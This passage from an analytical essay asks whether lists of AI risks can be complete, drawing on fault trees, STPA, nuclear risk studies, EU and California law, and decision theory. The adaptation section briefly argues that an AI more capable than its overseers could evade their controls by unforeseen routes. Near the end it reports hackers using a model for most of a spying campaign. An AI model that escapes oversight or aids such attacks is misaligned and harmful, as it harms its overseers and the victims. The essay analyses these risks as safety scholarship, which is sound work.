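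The first version, in August 2024, had about 770 entries from 43 frameworks, or 18 per framework. The nine frameworks added in December 2025 contributed about 200 more, or 22 each. Two entries can describe the same danger in different words, so these counts do not show that new frameworks still contain new risks. Counting how often the team has to change its headings to fit a new framework would be more informative. The December additions did include frameworks on AI-controlled robots and on AI systems that carry out scientific experiments, so pooling does add new subjects once people have written about them.

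A list designed to be complete can also draw attention to neglected risks. For example, TASRA's Type 1 highlights risks from interactions among several AI systems, and only 7% of the pooled frameworks include such risks.

### Fault trees and event trees

Safety engineers usually start with a particular system and ask the same questions about each of its parts. For example, a hospital might use an AI model to recommend doses of a strong painkiller. A pharmacist approves each recommendation, and an electronic pump delivers the drug and blocks any dose above a fixed limit.

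A fault tree works backwards from the event engineers want to prevent, here an overdose. They write down what would have to go wrong for it to happen, then what could cause each failure. An overdose reaches the patient if the model recommends one, the pharmacist misses it and the pump's limit fails. The model may recommend one because somebody entered the patient's weight incorrectly or because it misread the patient's notes.

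Engineers multiply the probabilities of failures that must all happen, and add the probabilities of rare alternatives. Suppose each of the two causes affects 1 recommendation in 1,000, the pharmacist misses 5% of overdoses and the pump's limit fails 1% of the time. The chance of an overdose is then

(0.001 + 0.001) × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one per million recommendations. This assumes that the failures are independent. If the pharmacist has stopped checking carefully because the model is nearly always right, and now misses half of the overdoses, the risk is ten times higher.

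An event tree starts with a failure and traces what follows. Out of a million recommendations, 2,000 are overdoses. The pharmacist catches 1,900 of these, the pump blocks 99 of the remaining 100, and one reaches a patient. The engineers can then ask what happens next, such as whether a nurse notices in time.

As Critch and Russell explain, a fault tree covers every possible failure if the branches at each point are logically exhaustive. The hospital's engineers could ensure this by adding "any other cause" next to the wrong weight and the misread notes. But they couldn't put a number on that branch or use it to identify a repair, and the same is true of "anything else" on the ministry's list. A fault tree also covers only the event at its top, so the engineers would need a separate tree for patients who suffer because the model recommended too little painkiller.

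### STPA: asking how each instruction could be unsafe

The tree above covers only parts that fail, but accidents can also come from interactions between working parts. Engineers in aviation, rail and defence already use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for both causes. It treats safety as a matter of control, with people and machines keeping the system within safe limits by giving instructions and receiving feedback about the results.

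*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) divides the method into four stages. Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a dangerous state of the whole system, such as a patient having too much painkiller in their blood. The analysts restate each hazard as a constraint, in this case that no patient may have too much painkiller in their blood. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and the feedback each controller gets. Next, they ask how every instruction in the diagram could be unsafe. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe instruction.

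For the instruction to deliver a dose, the third stage might look like this:

| How the instruction could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | A patient in severe pain gets no painkiller |
| It is harmful in itself | The dose is ten times too large |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | A second dose arrives before the first has worn off |
| It lasts for the wrong length of time | The pump keeps running after the patient's breathing slows |

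*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a slightly longer set of questions, which distinguishes an instruction that stops too early from one that goes on too long. With either set, analysts ask every question about every instruction. If a diagram has 20 instructions and there are four questions, the analysts have 80 boxes to fill, and anyone can see which ones are still empty. They also ask the same questions about safety measures, and may find, for instance, that a filter that checks a model's outputs can suppress correct answers.

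STPA can help find losses like the double dose, in which no component fails. Suppose a nurse gives a painkiller by hand at noon, but the dose does not appear in the hospital's records until one o'clock. At half past twelve, the model calculates the right dose from the records it has. The pharmacist checks it against the same records and approves it, and it is below the pump's limit. The patient gets two doses in half an hour, although the model, the pharmacist and the pump all worked as intended. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the more general point that a loss involving AI can occur even when every component in a control loop is operating properly.

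STPA also offers the best answer to the objection that nobody can list every cause, because a constraint can apply whatever the cause. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities. Another constraint requires the system to detect any shortfall and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. This would help whether the model had improved because of better tools, a new way of prompting it, or something nobody had considered, but only if the improvement could be measured.

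There is some evidence that the method finds real problems. Mylius describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Google's report estimated that catching the defects they found would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, had it been done at the outset. However, the pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services, and the estimate was made in hindsight. Mylius's own demonstration on frontier AI covers a single scenario and supports only the conclusion that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss.

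The guarantee also covers only what is in the diagram. Analysts who left out the nurse would never find the double dose, even if they filled in all 80 boxes. Analysts also choose which losses to include. Mylius defines losses as outcomes that stakeholders find unacceptable, so the analysis may miss harm to people whom nobody treated as stakeholders. A hospital could draw a reasonably full diagram of one ward, but a general-purpose model may have millions of users, and its developer does not know what many of them have connected it to.

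### Completeness uncertainty

Nuclear engineers handle completeness uncertainty differently depending on whether they know what their risk model leaves out, according to *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017). A PRA, or probabilistic risk assessment, combines event trees and fault trees into a model of a plant. Engineers may know, for example, that their model excludes earthquakes or accidents that happen while the reactor is shut down. They may have left these out because they lacked the time or money to include them, or because they believed the added risk was very small.

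When the engineers know what the model omits, they can extend it or calculate a worst case. Suppose the hospital's analysts left out power cuts because they do not know how the pump behaves after one, but they know that power cuts interrupt one dose in ten million. Even if every interrupted dose became an overdose, the total risk would rise only from 1 to 1.1 per million, so they can safely leave power cuts out of the tree.

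Nobody can do this calculation for an unrecognised cause, so Drouin and colleagues rely on other protections, such as safety margins. If the hospital will accept up to ten overdoses per million doses and its model predicts one, unrecognised causes could add nine times as much risk as all the recognised ones without exceeding the limit.

The margin still has to be large enough. Some risk analysts have tried to estimate the size needed by comparing the risks engineers knew about with the risks that turned out to exist, using about 60 years of experience with spacecraft, reactors and aircraft. General-purpose AI has a much shorter history, and developers release new models far more often than anyone builds a new type of reactor, so a margin for AI would rest on weaker evidence.

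### Open and closed lists in law

Unlike an engineer's list, a legal list determines which risks companies must assess, and therefore which they may ignore. The European Union requires companies to extend its list, while California uses a definition with fixed contents.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a voluntary way to comply. Companies that sign it must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

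Companies must also look for risks beyond the four named in the code. They start with five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples include major accidents, threats to critical infrastructure, concentration of power and harm to "non-human welfare", which would at least prompt an assessor to think about animals. Companies must also consider serious incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the EU's AI Office. If they identify a further systemic risk, they must write scenarios for it, analyse it and decide whether it is acceptable, as they would for the four named risks.

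The code covers categories of harm and some of the pathways to them. Its five types of risk are broad enough to include almost any serious harm, and companies must use scenarios to describe how each harm could occur. Companies decide how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed they should be.

A risk also counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through the products that use the model. The faulty update in the ministry's example would probably meet the last two conditions. It might fail the first, because a much weaker model could also stop the water companies and hospitals if they all depended on it. A company could follow the code carefully, think of this risk, and still conclude that the code did not require it to do anything about it.

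The duty to search for risks also gives companies an incentive to search carelessly. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a company repeats the process until the level of risk is acceptable across all the risks it has identified, so a company that overlooks risks has less work to do. The code partly compensates by requiring companies to reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months after releasing a model, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident or near miss suggests that the risks are unacceptable.

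California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" has a threshold of harm, which is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, in the wording of a California State Assembly analysis, or about $1 billion in damage. It also names three kinds of conduct by a model, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* summarises. The two lists overlap, but less than their headings suggest:

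| Risk | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Models that enable attacks or accidents | Expert-level help with creating or releasing a weapon |
| Cyberattacks | Models that enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Attacks by a model without meaningful human intervention |
| Loss of control | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | A model evades the control of its developer or user |
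| Manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers | Not named |
| Other crimes | Not named | Crimes by a model without meaningful human intervention |
| Other risks | Companies must look for them | No equivalent category |

Suppose a criminal group uses a model to find a flaw in a water company's software and then carries out the attack itself. The EU code's heading covers this, but California's cyberattack heading does not, because people are directing the attack.

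Under the Act, a harm must both pass the threshold and involve one of the three kinds of conduct. Medical software that recommended the wrong doses nationwide could therefore kill thousands of people without meeting the definition. The risk must also be "foreseeable", which excludes dangers that a developer could not reasonably have anticipated.

According to the bill's official digest, which CalMatters reproduces, large developers must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk "as defined". That reporting duty would not cover a company's assessment of mass manipulation that involved none of the listed conduct. But with a fixed definition, companies know what they have to assess, and officials can check whether they have done it. It is much harder to prove that a company did not search hard enough for a risk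 nobody had named.

### How companies choose their categories

Bengio and colleagues found that AI companies' own safety frameworks mostly concentrate on the same few dangers: weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. Mylius looked at how Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI said they identified hazards, and found that their frameworks mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method. The companies were therefore building their lists in much the same way as the panels and brainstorming groups, and could also miss hazards that nobody in the room had suggested.

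Mylius argues that developers cannot be highly confident that they have missed no significant risk unless they use a systematic method. This is persuasive up to a point, because a company that never asked what happens when a safeguard acts too late has no reason to think it has covered that possibility. But a systematic method can still miss things, as it did when the hospital left out its nurse. A company could combine the approaches by asking outsiders to criticise its diagram before it fills in the boxes, since outsiders are most useful for finding a controller, a user or a loss that the analysts forgot to draw.

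## The case that no list can be complete

Outsiders who criticise a company's diagram may notice that it omits the nurse, but they cannot show that it omits nothing else. Some people go further and argue that no list of AI risks could ever be complete. Their arguments come from fields including combinatorics, decision theory and chess. These arguments are stronger against some kinds of completeness than others, and each has a serious reply.

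### Combinations

The Delphi panel rated its 24 categories of risk one at a time, but a real disaster could easily involve several. For example, false information could send people towards a chemical leak that a cyberattack had caused. The 24 categories give 276 pairs and 2,024 triples. Order can matter too, because false information does different damage before an attack than after it. Counting each order separately gives 12,144 triples. Specifying which of the panel's 14 industries and which of its seven kinds of actor suffer the harm brings the total to about 1.19 million. One person spending an hour on each would need almost 600 years of full-time work.

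The argument runs as follows:

1. Risks can combine to cause harm that none of them would cause alone.
2. The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of risks.
3. A list with full pathway coverage would have to describe every combination that matters, and assessors have limited time.
4. Therefore no assessor can write such a list.

The best reply is that most combinations add nothing new. A pair needs its own entry only if the two risks together are more likely or more harmful than their separate entries suggest. A chatbot that leaks private conversations and a fault in the power grid could occur in the same week without affecting each other, so nobody would need a separate plan for the pair. If each category interacted strongly with only three others, there would be 36 pairs to study instead of 276.

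Long lists of possibilities often shrink on inspection. Fröhling and colleagues built a simulated brainstorming group that produced between 86 and 110 consequences for each product. They reduced these to between 27 and 47 distinct risks, partly by removing duplicates.

However, somebody has to look at a combination before dismissing it. At 15 minutes each, the 276 pairs would take about 69 hours. A government could easily manage that, but it could not review a million combinations the same way, so it would have to skip most of them as unlikely. Three independent events with a 1% chance each will coincide only one time in a million. This estimate doesn't hold when the events have a common cause, as with the faulty update in the ministry's example. Ziosi and colleagues count complex interactions as an open problem in AI risk management because existing techniques capture them poorly.

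### Generality

Risk management normally begins with what a product is for. The maker of an infusion pump knows that hospitals will use it to deliver drugs and can work through what might go wrong. This is harder for the maker of a general-purpose model, because the model's hazards depend partly on how people use it, and users and developers keep finding new uses after release. A list written at release will therefore omit hazards that depend on a use nobody has found yet.

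Ziosi and colleagues explain that better testing before release only partly solves this. What a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it, and many harms appear only after other companies have built it into their products. Waiting for such harms to appear also has a drawback. Fröhling and colleagues describe the "Collingridge dilemma", in which people have the most power to shape a technology early on, when they know least about its consequences.

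New uses do not always bring new kinds of harm. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, give the example of Enrico Fermi, who created the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in December 1942. People already knew about electricity and explosions, and Fermi added a new way of producing them. A list of ways to destroy a city written in 1930 would have left out nuclear fission, but a list of outcomes a country should prepare for could still have included the destruction of a city.

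The best reply to the argument from generality is that people will always find new things to do with a model, but what a population needs to stay alive changes much more slowly. A water company can plan for a week without pumps even if it doesn't know which software will stop them. A developer can also revise its list as new uses appear, and restrict uses it has not yet assessed. The argument is therefore weaker against a list that people keep up to date than against one presented as final. But even a constantly revised list will lag behind events, and the lag is most dangerous when millions of people adopt a new use within weeks.

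### Future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper made a more general argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and that nobody can use scientific methods to predict what people will discover, because anyone who could fully describe a future discovery would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history.

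The argument, applied to AI, is that some harms will depend on scientific discoveries nobody has made yet, perhaps a new way of training models or a new kind of weapon. Nobody can describe today how those harms would happen, however much time or money they have.

This kind of ignorance is hard to tell from an incomplete search, as historical examples show. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, discuss Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904, when some people thought imported coal was a viable alternative. Decision-makers did not consider climate change, which is now one of the best reasons for choosing hydropower. Yet scientists had discovered in the 19th century that human activity could warm the planet, although the idea did not become widely known until the 1970s. An unusually thorough panel might have found it in 1904.

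Popper's argument does not rule out a list that covers risks by category. Karni and Vierø give syphilis as an example of a consequence that was new to Europeans after Columbus's voyages. Europeans already knew about venereal disease, so a list with that heading would have covered syphilis before any European doctor had seen a case, although it would not have helped a doctor treat one.

Popper rejected the idea that history follows laws that let people foretell its course, but he did not claim that every social prediction was impossible. People can also know that surprises are coming without knowing what they will be. Steele and Stefánsson argue that nobody can predict what they will become aware of, but people do learn to recognise the situations in which they are likely to have missed something.

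Their example is a conservationist who wants to release a moth to eat an invasive cactus. She considers whether the moth will eat the cactus, but not whether it might become a pest itself. The moth that Australia released in the 1920s eradicated the cactus, but some of the country's other attempts to control pests by introducing species ended badly. A conservationist who knew that record could reasonably expect an unpleasant surprise and test the moth in an enclosure first. A company releasing a new kind of AI model could likewise start with a small group of users.

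### Unawareness

Decision theorists have studied what happens when a person has not thought of a possibility. This is a problem for the usual mathematics of risk, which starts from a full list of possibilities.

Economists generally use a model that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. It contains actions, consequences and "states of the world", and each state specifies what every action would lead to. As Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, explain, Savage's decision-maker does not know which state is the true one, but she does know every possible action and every possible consequence. Suppose the ministry from the earlier example is deciding whether to let essential services share one AI model. With two actions and two consequences, there are four states:

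| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let services share a model | All services run | All services run | One service fails | One service fails |
| Make them use separate models | All services run | One service fails | All services run | One service fails |

The ministry gives each state a probability, and the four must add up to 100%. If officials have not imagined every service failing in the same week, no column contains that event, and they in effect give it a probability of zero. More evidence alone will not fix this, because Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities, can rule out a column or shift probability between columns but cannot add one.

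Adding the third consequence would require nine columns instead of four. If officials instead thought of a third action, such as keeping staff ready to run the pumps by hand, they would need eight columns. In general, m actions and n consequences give n^m states, so even a fairly short list can produce an enormous table.

Perhaps the model could at least represent somebody who has missed a possibility. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that it cannot, given assumptions that look harmless. They imagine a man who is having a house built and does not foresee that city regulations might forbid his driveway. (The economist Oliver Hart had made this mistake with his own home.) They require three things of anyone who is unaware of a possibility:

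- He does not know that it is true, and does not know that he does not know.
- He never knows that he is unaware of that particular possibility.
- He is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Standard models add that people know anything that is true in every state. The contradiction then takes four steps:

1. Suppose the man is unaware of the regulations. By the third requirement, he is unaware of his own unawareness.
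2. By the first requirement, applied to that unawareness, he does not know that he does not know about it.
3. By the second requirement, he never knows about it. "He does not know that he is unaware of the regulations" is therefore true in every state.
4. Since people know whatever is true in every state, he knows that he does not know about it, which contradicts step 2.

In such a model, nobody can be unaware of anything. Dekel and colleagues also tried a weaker assumption, that people only have to recognise obvious truths about things they are aware of, such as "either it will rain or it won't". Under this assumption, anyone who was unaware of one thing was unaware of everything and knew nothing.

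For lists of AI risks, the argument is that a standard risk calculation needs every possible state, but assessors are unaware of some states and cannot tell which ones. They therefore cannot calculate the total risk or confirm that their list is complete. Even if a ministry listed every pathway by extraordinary luck, it could not check that it had. The theorem also does not show how many AI risks are missing from any actual list.

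Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, dispute how much the theorem proves. The theorem requires the three conditions to hold in every state of the model, including states that only represent what the person believes. If the conditions need to hold only in the states that represent real situations, a standard model can include unawareness. But Fritz and Lederman also prove a new impossibility result for any kind of awareness in which being aware of "A and B" means being aware of A and of B separately.

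They also distinguish failing to attend to something from lacking the concepts to think of it. A police inspector in a Sherlock Holmes story overlooks that a dog did nothing in the night, but he understands it as soon as Holmes mentions it. Brainstorming, checklists and language models can all help people notice what they have overlooked, but are much less likely to help people who lack the concept altogether.

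The best practical reply is to add a row for "something we have not thought of" and give it a probability. This row is useful for budgeting, because a ministry that puts 5% on an unknown disaster has a reason to keep money and staff in reserve, but it does not help anyone find a risk. Some philosophers consider such catch-all entries defective, but de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that the case against them fails. Karni and Vierø (2014) have also built a model of people who expect to discover things they cannot yet imagine. Adding a catch-all still means accepting that the list lacks some pathways, and somebody has to decide whether to give it a probability of 5% or 50%.

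### Updating after a surprise

When officials think of a new possibility, they need to fit it into their existing probability estimates. Under the rule that Karni and Vierø call "reverse Bayesianism", officials lower the probabilities of the old possibilities but keep the ratios between them the same.

Suppose the ministry gives a pathogen attack a 1% chance, a grid attack 2%, and neither 97%, ignoring the chance of both. It then thinks of the faulty update and decides that this deserves 10%. The old possibilities must share the remaining 90%:

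| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogen attack | 1% | 0.9% |
| Grid attack | 2% | 1.8% |
| Faulty update | Not considered | 10% |
| None of these | 97% | 87.3% |

A grid attack is still twice as likely as a pathogen attack, so the ministry can keep much of its earlier work instead of starting again whenever somebody notices an omission. But the rule does not determine the 10%, which has to come from somewhere else. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this and reply that ordinary Bayesian theory has a similar gap, since it does not specify which probabilities a person should start with.

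Keeping the old ratios is not always sensible either. Suppose the ministry learned about the faulty update by discovering that all its essential services depend on one model. Officials should then also worry more about cyberattacks, because attackers could target the shared model, but their estimate for pathogens might not change. Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality, because people who become aware of something new may also revise the relative probabilities of the old possibilities.

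### Adaptation

Attackers, unlike faulty updates, choose their targets. They can look for pathways that defenders have not blocked, so a list may become less useful as soon as the ministry acts on it. This argument assumes that attackers have alternatives and can find out or guess what defenders have prepared for. If so, they are likely to choose an attack that is not on the defenders' list.

In the ministry's example, an AI-assisted attack on the grid accounts for 1,000 of the 12,000 expected deaths. Suppose the ministry makes that attack impossible, and the attackers switch to an unlisted but equally deadly attack on food supplies. Total expected deaths stay at 12,000. The list now accounts for 5,000 of them instead of 6,000, so its harm coverage falls from 50% to 42%.

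But attackers will usually do worse with their second choice, because they preferred the first for a reason. If the attack on food supplies is half as likely to succeed, it accounts for 500 expected deaths, and the ministry has reduced the total to 11,500. Blocking the easiest attacks is worthwhile even if some attackers adapt. Stocks of clean water and spare hospital beds help against several kinds of attack, so they are harder for attackers to work around.

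The argument becomes more troubling if the opponent is an AI system more capable than the analysts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, illustrated the problem in 2008 with the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky could not predict Kasparov's moves, because anyone who could do that reliably could play as well as Kasparov, but he could predict that Kasparov would beat a weaker player. By analogy, analysts might be able to predict that a more capable AI system would win a conflict with them, but not how. Their list could include "loss of control" as a category, but not every route to it.

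A prediction of the outcome can still be enough to act on. A chess player who expects to lose can decline the game or demand that the champion start without a queen. Similarly, a developer can refuse to deploy a model, or limit the computers and accounts it can reach. These limits work only if the model cannot get around them, and a developer, unlike a chess player, does not know every move the other side could make. The analogy also assumes that the AI system has goals that conflict with people's, which is a separate question.

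### Reflexivity

Publishing a list also changes the behaviour of people who don't want to cause harm. A utility may read about the faulty update and install a backup. A company may concentrate on the risks its regulator has named and move staff away from the rest. Somebody else might get the idea for an attack from the list. The argument is that the size of each risk depends on how people behave, so these reactions make the published list less accurate.

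For a single estimate, there is a neat mathematical reply. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecaster can sometimes allow for the public's reaction in advance. Suppose a utility spends more on safety when the published risk of failure is higher, and that

actual risk = 6% − (0.5 × published risk).

If a forecaster publishes 6%, the utility reacts strongly and the actual risk falls to 3%, so the forecast is wrong. If the forecaster publishes 4%, the actual risk is also 4%. Under fairly general conditions, at least one such self-consistent forecast exists, as long as small changes in the published number cause only small changes in behaviour.

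This reply is hard to apply to a whole list. A forecaster can adjust a percentage slightly, but a list either includes a pathway or does not, and a single new entry could give an attacker an idea. The forecaster also has to know how people will react, which is difficult when the risk is new.

A more practical reply is that the list is meant to change behaviour. If the ministry eliminated the four risks it had listed, it would halve the expected deaths, but the list would account for none of those that remained. Anyone judging the list should therefore measure its harm coverage before people act on it. For some risks, researchers could also publish only the general category and give the details to the people who can fix the problem.

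### What survives the replies

Assessors cannot achieve full pathway coverage, because there are too many combinations to examine and some pathways depend on uses and discoveries that do not exist yet. Even if they had found every pathway, they could not confirm it. These arguments do not rule out category coverage, but that is easy to achieve, as the ministry's two headings showed.

None of these arguments establishes how much of the expected harm a good list leaves out. A list could omit a million pathways that together account for 1% of the expected deaths, or a single pathway that accounts for half. How much harm a list covers is therefore an empirical question, and the best available evidence is how earlier lists compared with what happened afterwards.

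## How much have past exercises missed?

Later events can show that a list missed a category of risk, missed a pathway, or included a pathway but badly misjudged its scale, meaning how often it would occur or how many people it would hurt. Missed pathways would support the critics of lists, but would not count against people who claim only to identify broad categories. Missed categories would be more serious because they would count against that claim too.

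AI has a short record, so it helps to begin with cars, reactors and conservation.

### Taking branches out of a fault tree

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice omissions from a list of things that can go wrong. Their example was a car that won't start. According to a later account, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), 93 students saw a diagram with six named causes (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh heading, "all other problems". Two smaller groups saw only three of the named causes, plus "all other problems". Everyone divided 100 starting failures among the headings they saw.

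The students with the full diagram attributed 39% of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to "other". Anyone who did not see those three headings should therefore have put about 46.8% under "other". The researchers also ran the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience.

| Who saw the shortened diagram | Causes removed | Share "other" should have received | Share it did receive |
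|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The instructions had warned people that the list of causes was probably incomplete. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought that starting failures were less common. If officials react the same way, an incomplete list of AI risks could make them think AI is safer overall, even if the list ends with a row for "anything else".

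Slovic and colleagues slightly understate the difference between mechanics and students when they conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches. Mechanics who saw the full diagram gave 6% to "other". Measured from that baseline, mechanics who saw the shortened diagram went about 40% of the way to the right answer, while students who saw it went only 16% of the way. With 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other, the difference could be luck, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still failed to adjust completely. These results are modest support for asking experts, but also a reason not to rely on them to spot what someone else's list leaves out.

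An important limit of the experiment is that it asked people to estimate percentages, not to name missing causes. A mechanic asked "what else could it be?" would surely have mentioned the ignition. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to test three explanations for the mistake: the missing causes do not come to mind, people are unsure what each heading includes, and they treat the diagram as a credible guide to what matters. If credibility is part of the reason, a list from a government or a famous university could be more misleading than an anonymous one with the same gaps.

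### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

In 1972, the US Atomic Energy Commission began the first full attempt to calculate the risk of a nuclear reactor accident. More than 50 people worked on it for about three years, using fault trees and event trees. Robert Budnitz, a physicist who later reviewed the work, said it aimed to find every accident sequence that mattered and calculate its probability. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over as regulator, published the final Reactor Safety Study in October 1975.

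On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. After a pump failed, a relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open, while the control panel indicated that it had closed. The reactor slowly lost its cooling water. Operators, misled by their instruments, switched off pumps they needed.

The study identified the right category of accident. According to Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, engineers had previously concentrated on large breaks, in which a reactor loses a lot of coolant at once, but the study showed that small breaks were more important than they had thought. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study* adds that the study identified operator error as a significant contributor to the risk of a meltdown.

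The study did not include the exact pathway of the Three Mile Island accident. Bartel notes that it contained no sequence in which operators turned off the pumps because somebody had misread a meter. This is not quite a fair test, because the study examined only two reactors, and the one most like Three Mile Island came from a different manufacturer and had different steam generators.

The study predicted the scale of the harm reasonably well. It had said that the containment building would hold even if the core was badly damaged, and the accident gave the public no significant dose of radiation. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400*, a Los Alamos analysis, found the study's probability for such a release consistent with the accident, which came after about 400 reactor-years of commercial operation in the United States. But one accident is a weak test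 of a probability, because it can't rule out very different rates. The chance of at least one accident of this kind by then would be 63% if they happened once in 400 reactor-years on average, and still 18% if they happened once in 2,000.

Forty years later, Budnitz said the study had missed no important accident sequences. He knew the subject well, but he was also a former head of research at the NRC, speaking at an NRC event, and which sequences count as "important" is partly a matter of judgement.

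He had been more cautious in 1978, as a member of the committee that reviewed the study. In their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called it "conceptually impossible" for such trees to be complete in a mathematical sense. They argued that analysts should instead show, with reasonable assurance, that the omissions made only small contributions to the risk. They therefore gave up on full pathway coverage and asked for high harm coverage, which they were not convinced the study had achieved. They doubted its conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the total risk. They were also certain that it had understated its margins of error, though they could not say by how much.

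In March 1975, seven months before the final version of the Reactor Safety Study came out, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables. Slovic and colleagues report that the fire damaged all five of the plant's emergency core-cooling systems because their cables ran too close together. The Reactor Safety Study did estimate the chance of core damage from a similar fire, in an appendix, but it included the estimate only because of the accident.

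The study's biggest failure may have been that too few people used it. It had found that small breaks and human error were important, but six months before Three Mile Island, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this.

### What a scored horizon scan can measure

A horizon scan is a search for early signs of developments that could become important. In 2009, a group of conservationists picked 15 little-known issues that might have large effects on the world's wildlife. In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) looked through scientific papers and news coverage to see what had become of each issue.

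According to *Ten Years On*, five of the 15 topics, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had had widespread effects. Six had had moderate effects, one had had a low effect, and three had not emerged. So 11 of the 15, or 73%, had at least moderate effects. That is impressive for topics chosen because few people knew about them, though the group that chose the topics also judged their effects.

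These figures show how many of the listed issues became important. Working out how many important issues the list missed would also require a count of all the issues that became important, which nobody had made. Suppose an independent panel, without seeing the 2009 scan, named the 40 developments that most affected conservation over the following decade. If all 11 of the scan's successful topics were among them, the scan would have covered 28% of what mattered. If the panel had named only 15 developments, including the same 11, the scan would have covered 73%.

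A fair score would also allow for the group's aim. A scan limited to 15 items is meant to draw attention to a few neglected subjects, so omitting deforestation, which conservationists already knew about, should not count against it.

### How much the average AI framework covers

Slattery and colleagues compared existing frameworks of AI risks in the March 2026 version of the AI Risk Repository. The frameworks covered an average of 8 of the repository's 24 subdomains, with the narrowest covering one and the broadest 20. Someone relying on an average framework would miss two-thirds of the subdomains that others had included.

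Coverage was much better at the level of the seven broad domains. More than three-quarters of the documents discussed failures and limitations of AI systems, and a similar share discussed social, economic and environmental harm. But a document counts towards a domain if it mentions any part of it, so one that discusses unreliable software and nothing else in that domain still counts as covering "AI system safety, failures & limitations".

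A document may score low because its subject is narrow rather than because its writers overlooked something. Thirteen of the 74 documents were about large language models and ten were about generative AI, so their writers had less reason to discuss autonomous weapons. Many never claimed to cover every risk from AI. The average of eight is a better measure of how much a typical document covers than of how well its writers searched for risks.

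The frameworks tend to omit the same risks. If each framework's eight subdomains had been picked at random, each subdomain would appear in about 25 of the 74 documents. AI welfare appears in two, and risks from several AI systems interacting appear in about five. Chance cannot plausibly explain numbers that low. The writers either shared a view of what belonged on such a list or overlooked the same risks.

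None of this reveals a category that every framework missed, because the 24 subdomains come from the frameworks themselves.

### The 2018 report on malicious use

One AI foresight exercise is old enough to compare with later events. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) drew on a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Its 26 authors considered how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI that already existed or could plausibly exist within five years. They grouped the threats under digital, physical and political security, and wrote short scenarios for each.

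| What the 2018 report described | What happened later |
|---|---|
| AI that automates much of a hacking operation | Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers had used its model Claude for 80–90% of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations |
| Fraudsters who imitate a victim's contacts, perhaps eventually on video | In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues |
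| Fabricated video of political leaders | In March 2022, a fake video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender |
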